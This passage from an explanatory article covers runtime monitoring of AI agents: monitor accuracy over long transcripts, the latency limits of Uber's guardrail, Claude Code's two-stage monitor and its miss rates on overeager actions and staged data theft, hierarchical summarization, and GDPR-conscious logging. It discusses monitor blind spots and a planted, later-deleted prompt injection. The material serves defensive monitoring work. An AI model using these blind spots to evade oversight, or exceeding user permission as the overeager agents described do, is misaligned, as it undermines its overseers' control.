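An operator therefore has to test the particular model at the transcript lengths it will handle in use. Averages can also hide problems within one model. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) found that adding irrelevant context makes some of a model's wrong answers right and some of its right answers wrong, so its overall accuracy can look stable. The size of the effect depends on the length and type of the context. The study covers language models in general, not monitors, but an attack that a monitor catches in a short transcript may similarly get through in a longer one, even if the overall detection rate hasn't changed.

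Extra context can make a monitor less accurate even when it contains the evidence. Chen and colleagues tested the text classifier Llama Guard on 300 actions, 172 of which it should have blocked. It blocked 134 of them when given only the current action, but only 92 when text from earlier in the session came first. Its accuracy fell from 87.3% to 73.3%, with no false alarms in either case. Llama Guard's designers built it to classify prompts and replies, not to trace data between tools, so the drop may reflect a poor match between the model and the task more than a general problem with longer input.

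A long session doesn't always make a monitor worse at catching obvious threats. In the experiment with 1,053 paid testers, people blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the monitor in Claude Code blocked the same share however long the session had lasted. Because each command was clearly dangerous by itself, the experiment doesn't show whether the monitor could connect a subtle threat with something that happened a hundred steps earlier.

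### Limits that keep a monitor fast

A monitor that must approve each action also makes the user wait. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber keeps this delay short. Uber's guardrail checks each request before it reaches a customer-facing agent and each reply before it reaches the user. It doesn't check the tool calls in between, so it covers less than the runtime monitors in the earlier sections, but it works under the same time pressure.

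The team set a target of less than 100 milliseconds for 90% of checks, and three choices help the guardrail meet it:

- The model answers with a single token, "allow" or "block", so almost all of the time goes into reading.
- Every prompt starts with the same instructions and policy, which make up about 93% of the input, so the server can reuse its saved results for that part.
- The guardrail rejects any prompt longer than 4,096 tokens before the model reads it.

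On one accelerator chip, the median check took between 19 and 25 milliseconds as the load rose from 5 to 50 requests per second, and 90% of checks finished within about 61 milliseconds. The slowest 1% took at least 77 milliseconds at the lightest load and 104 at the heaviest. These times don't include the network or the rest of the application.

The cap affects few requests. In a sample of 23,738 production prompts, 85.7% had fewer than 1,000 tokens and 2.1% exceeded the cap. Rejecting long prompts is safer than truncating them, because an attacker could pad a truncated message so that the harmful part was cut off. But rejecting them presumably turns away some legitimate users. Pal and colleagues report that the guardrail wrongly blocks less than 1% of legitimate interactions in production, but this figure probably leaves out prompts rejected for length.

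A monitor with a limit this small can't read whole sessions. In the 200-step example, the transcript would pass 4,096 tokens at the fifth step, even without any instructions. Pal and colleagues don't claim to stop attacks spread over several turns, and they plan to add checks that take earlier turns into account. Those checks will need either a larger limit or a compact session state.

OpenAgentFlow, the monitor by Chen and colleagues, compares each proposed action with a bounded memory of sensitive values instead of rereading the transcript. In 99% of cases, checking its explicit rules took less than 0.1 milliseconds and the comparison with stored values took less than 0.5 milliseconds, roughly 40 times faster than the Uber guardrail's median.

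A fast check can also reduce how often the monitor needs a language model. On 1,220 recorded actions based on AgentDojo, OpenAgentFlow sent 502 to the model Qwen3.8-27B for a final decision, 59% fewer than if the model had judged every action. These included 346 of the 352 unsafe actions. The full system caught 340 unsafe actions and wrongly interfered with 2.0% of the safe ones. When the same model judged all 1,220 actions directly, it caught 347 unsafe actions but wrongly interfered with 11.4% of the safe ones. Part of the improvement may come from the written policy that decides which actions need review, rather than from reading less.

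### What Claude Code's monitor leaves out

The monitor in Claude Code reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or the tools' results. When Anthropic gave it everything, it did worse on a test of actions that went beyond the user's instructions. Anthropic suspects that the longer transcript was harder to read and gave the agent more room to justify itself. When Anthropic gave it only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions of the three inputs, but it also blocked things that users had plainly requested. Anthropic gives no figures for either comparison, so the size of these effects is unclear.

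A separate probe scans each tool result as it arrives and, if the result looks like an attempt to redirect the agent, adds a warning to the agent's context. The probe reads each result once, so the computation it needs grows in proportion to the session's length. The monitor skips many actions, including file reads, searches and edits inside the project folder, because Anthropic considers them low-risk or easy to reverse.

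The monitor checks the remaining actions in two stages. The first answers yes or no without reasoning and leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons before deciding. The second stage's prompt differs only in its final instruction, so nearly all of it is already in the cache.

| | Harmless calls blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Staged data thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
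| Number of cases | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Reasoning removes most of the false alarms, but also some correct ones. The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so its 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%.

A stress test summarized in besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* found much higher error rates. Across 128 scenarios, the monitor let through 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the user's permission and blocked 22 of 111 that didn't. Some of the misses never reached the model because Claude Code allows those actions automatically, but among the 160 actions that did reach it, the miss rate was still about 70%. The researchers wrote the prompts, and another Claude model labeled the actions with human checking, so the rates may not carry over to ordinary work. They do suggest that the miss rate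 depends heavily on how clearly users state what they allow.

Anthropic has since given the monitor some selected facts instead of more of the transcript. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, for example, the monitor receives the current state of the code repository. Before code leaves the machine, the monitor is told whether the destination is public or private. The software looks up these facts when they are needed, so the monitor doesn't have to remember them. After these kinds of changes, the miss rate on attacks devised by the safety company Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had withheld some of the attacks while Anthropic worked on the monitor, so the improvement is less likely to be limited to attacks Anthropic had already seen.

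Leaving out context causes a problem when an agent hands work to a second agent. The first agent writes the second agent's instructions, which take the place of the user's messages, so every task looks authorized. The monitor checks the assignment before it goes out, while the user's words are still available. When the second agent finishes, the monitor reviews everything it did, in case something it read has redirected it. If the monitor finds a problem, it attaches a warning to the results but doesn't discard them.

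### Summaries of summaries

Some misuse is visible only in an account's overall activity. A request to click a button on a website may be part of a software test or of a "click farm", which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes the two steps Anthropic has used to look for such patterns since October 2024, when it launched a model that can operate a computer.

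A language model first summarizes each interaction, which may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, in a few hundred tokens covering what the user wanted and what happened. Hundreds of these summaries fit into one prompt, and a model uses them to write a report on the user's overall activity. The report rates the potential harm and cites representative interactions so that a person can check the originals. The system selects accounts for people to review, rather than approving each action beforehand as the monitor in Claude Code does.

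Anthropic's reviewers compared summaries with the original interactions and judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether an interaction was harmful. If the other 2% omit something important, a report that draws on 200 summaries would include about four incomplete ones. Those omissions hardly matter for a click farm, which repeats the same behavior many times, but they could hide an attack that depends on one decisive step.

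The reports are also harder to check than the summaries. If reviewers agreed that a report pointed to misuse, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of others. This can expose a false accusation, but it does little to reveal misuse missing from the report. But the system can detect things that nobody listed in advance. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its instructions didn't cover and a set of flags chosen beforehand could not have caught.

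### Secrets in the log

A full transcript copies everything the agent reads. In session A from the first section, the payroll file might be open only to the payroll office, but the transcript contains the same names and salaries, and security staff or an outside logging service may be able to read it. An agent that searches configuration files for credentials also leaves passwords in the transcript. Blocking the final email doesn't remove these copies, and neither does hiding tool results from the monitor if the company still records them elsewhere.

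A summary or other short record can need as much protection as a full one. Sumers and colleagues apply the same access rules to summaries as to the original conversations. OpenAgentFlow's bounded memory is small, but it consists of the values an intruder would want.

Article 5 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to limit personal data to what is relevant and necessary for a stated purpose, a principle called data minimisation, and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than that purpose requires. Security is a legitimate purpose, and the regulation doesn't ban transcripts. But if a monitor needs only a record that an agent opened the payroll file, its operator will find it hard to justify keeping every salary for years. If someone requests erasure, the company may also have to find and delete that person's data in its logs.

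By contrast, Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires systems classified as high-risk, such as an agent that screens job applications, to record events automatically so that people can identify risks and follow how the system operates. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that supply and use these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Most coding assistants would not be classified as high-risk. The Act requires records of relevant events but generally doesn't require a verbatim copy of everything the system read, so a company can often satisfy both the Act and data protection law with a log that omits most of the content.

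The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties from August 2, 2026 to most high-risk uses, and from August 2, 2027 to AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the first date to as late as December 2, 2027 and the second to as late as August 2, 2028. A company should check the Act's amended text before relying on any of these dates.

Default settings also tend to leave content out. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, has conventions for language models and agents. By default, software that follows them records facts such as the model's name and the number of tokens, but not the instructions, messages or replies. A developer can record the content in the log, or store it elsewhere and put only a reference in the log.

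Uber's guardrail takes a similar approach. Its routine records contain the decision, the agent, the policy version and the time taken, but no raw prompts or replies. These records are enough to show that an agent's block rate has doubled, but someone has to read actual messages to learn whether the extra blocks were mistakes. For debugging, Pal and colleagues keep a sample of the content, which they redact or shorten, restrict access to, and delete after a fixed period.

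### Keeping a trace instead of the content

A monitor can often replace content with something less revealing: a *label* such as "payroll, secret", a *reference* such as the original's file name and version, or a *hash*, a short code computed from the content. The same content always produces the same hash, and changing one character produces a completely different one.

| What the log holds for the payroll file | What an investigator can still do | What the investigator loses |
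|---|---|---|
| Full text | Read exactly what the agent read | Nothing, but the log now contains every salary |
| Reference | Open the original, if it still exists and access rules allow it | The text, if someone has changed or deleted the file |
| Hash | Check whether a given copy is identical to what the agent read | The text itself, and any match with a partial or edited copy |
| Label | Establish that the agent read secret payroll data | Which names and figures were involved |

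Labels are enough for the flag-based rules in the earlier sections, but the monitor can't use them to distinguish session A from session B. Hashing each salary separately would let the monitor recognize exact copies without storing the figures in plain text, though it would still miss rounded figures.

Hashes also protect short values poorly. There are only ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, so an intruder can hash all of them and see which one matches. A keyed hash prevents this by mixing in a secret key, as long as the intruder doesn't also obtain the key. Even then, the hash generally remains personal data under the GDPR for a company that can link it back to a person.

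With a reference and a hash, an investigator can find a file and check whether it has changed since the agent read it. If it has, the hash can't restore the earlier version, which is a serious weakness for web pages. In session A, an attacker could plant an instruction on the vendor's page and delete it after the agent's visit. The investigator could then tell from the log that the page had changed, but could not read the instruction or tell which other agents might have obeyed it.

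A company that logs only hashes or labels instead of content also can't repeat the monitor's judgment. If it keeps full transcripts and later adopts a better language model as its monitor, it can run that model on the old transcripts to look for attacks the earlier monitor missed.

A company could treat sources differently. It could keep the full text of public web pages for a limited time, since that text is usually less confidential and an attacker may remove it from the page. For the payroll file, it could keep a label, a keyed hash and a reference to a version that the payroll system preserves. Someone investigating session A could then read the planted instruction in the log, but would need the payroll office's permission to see the salaries.
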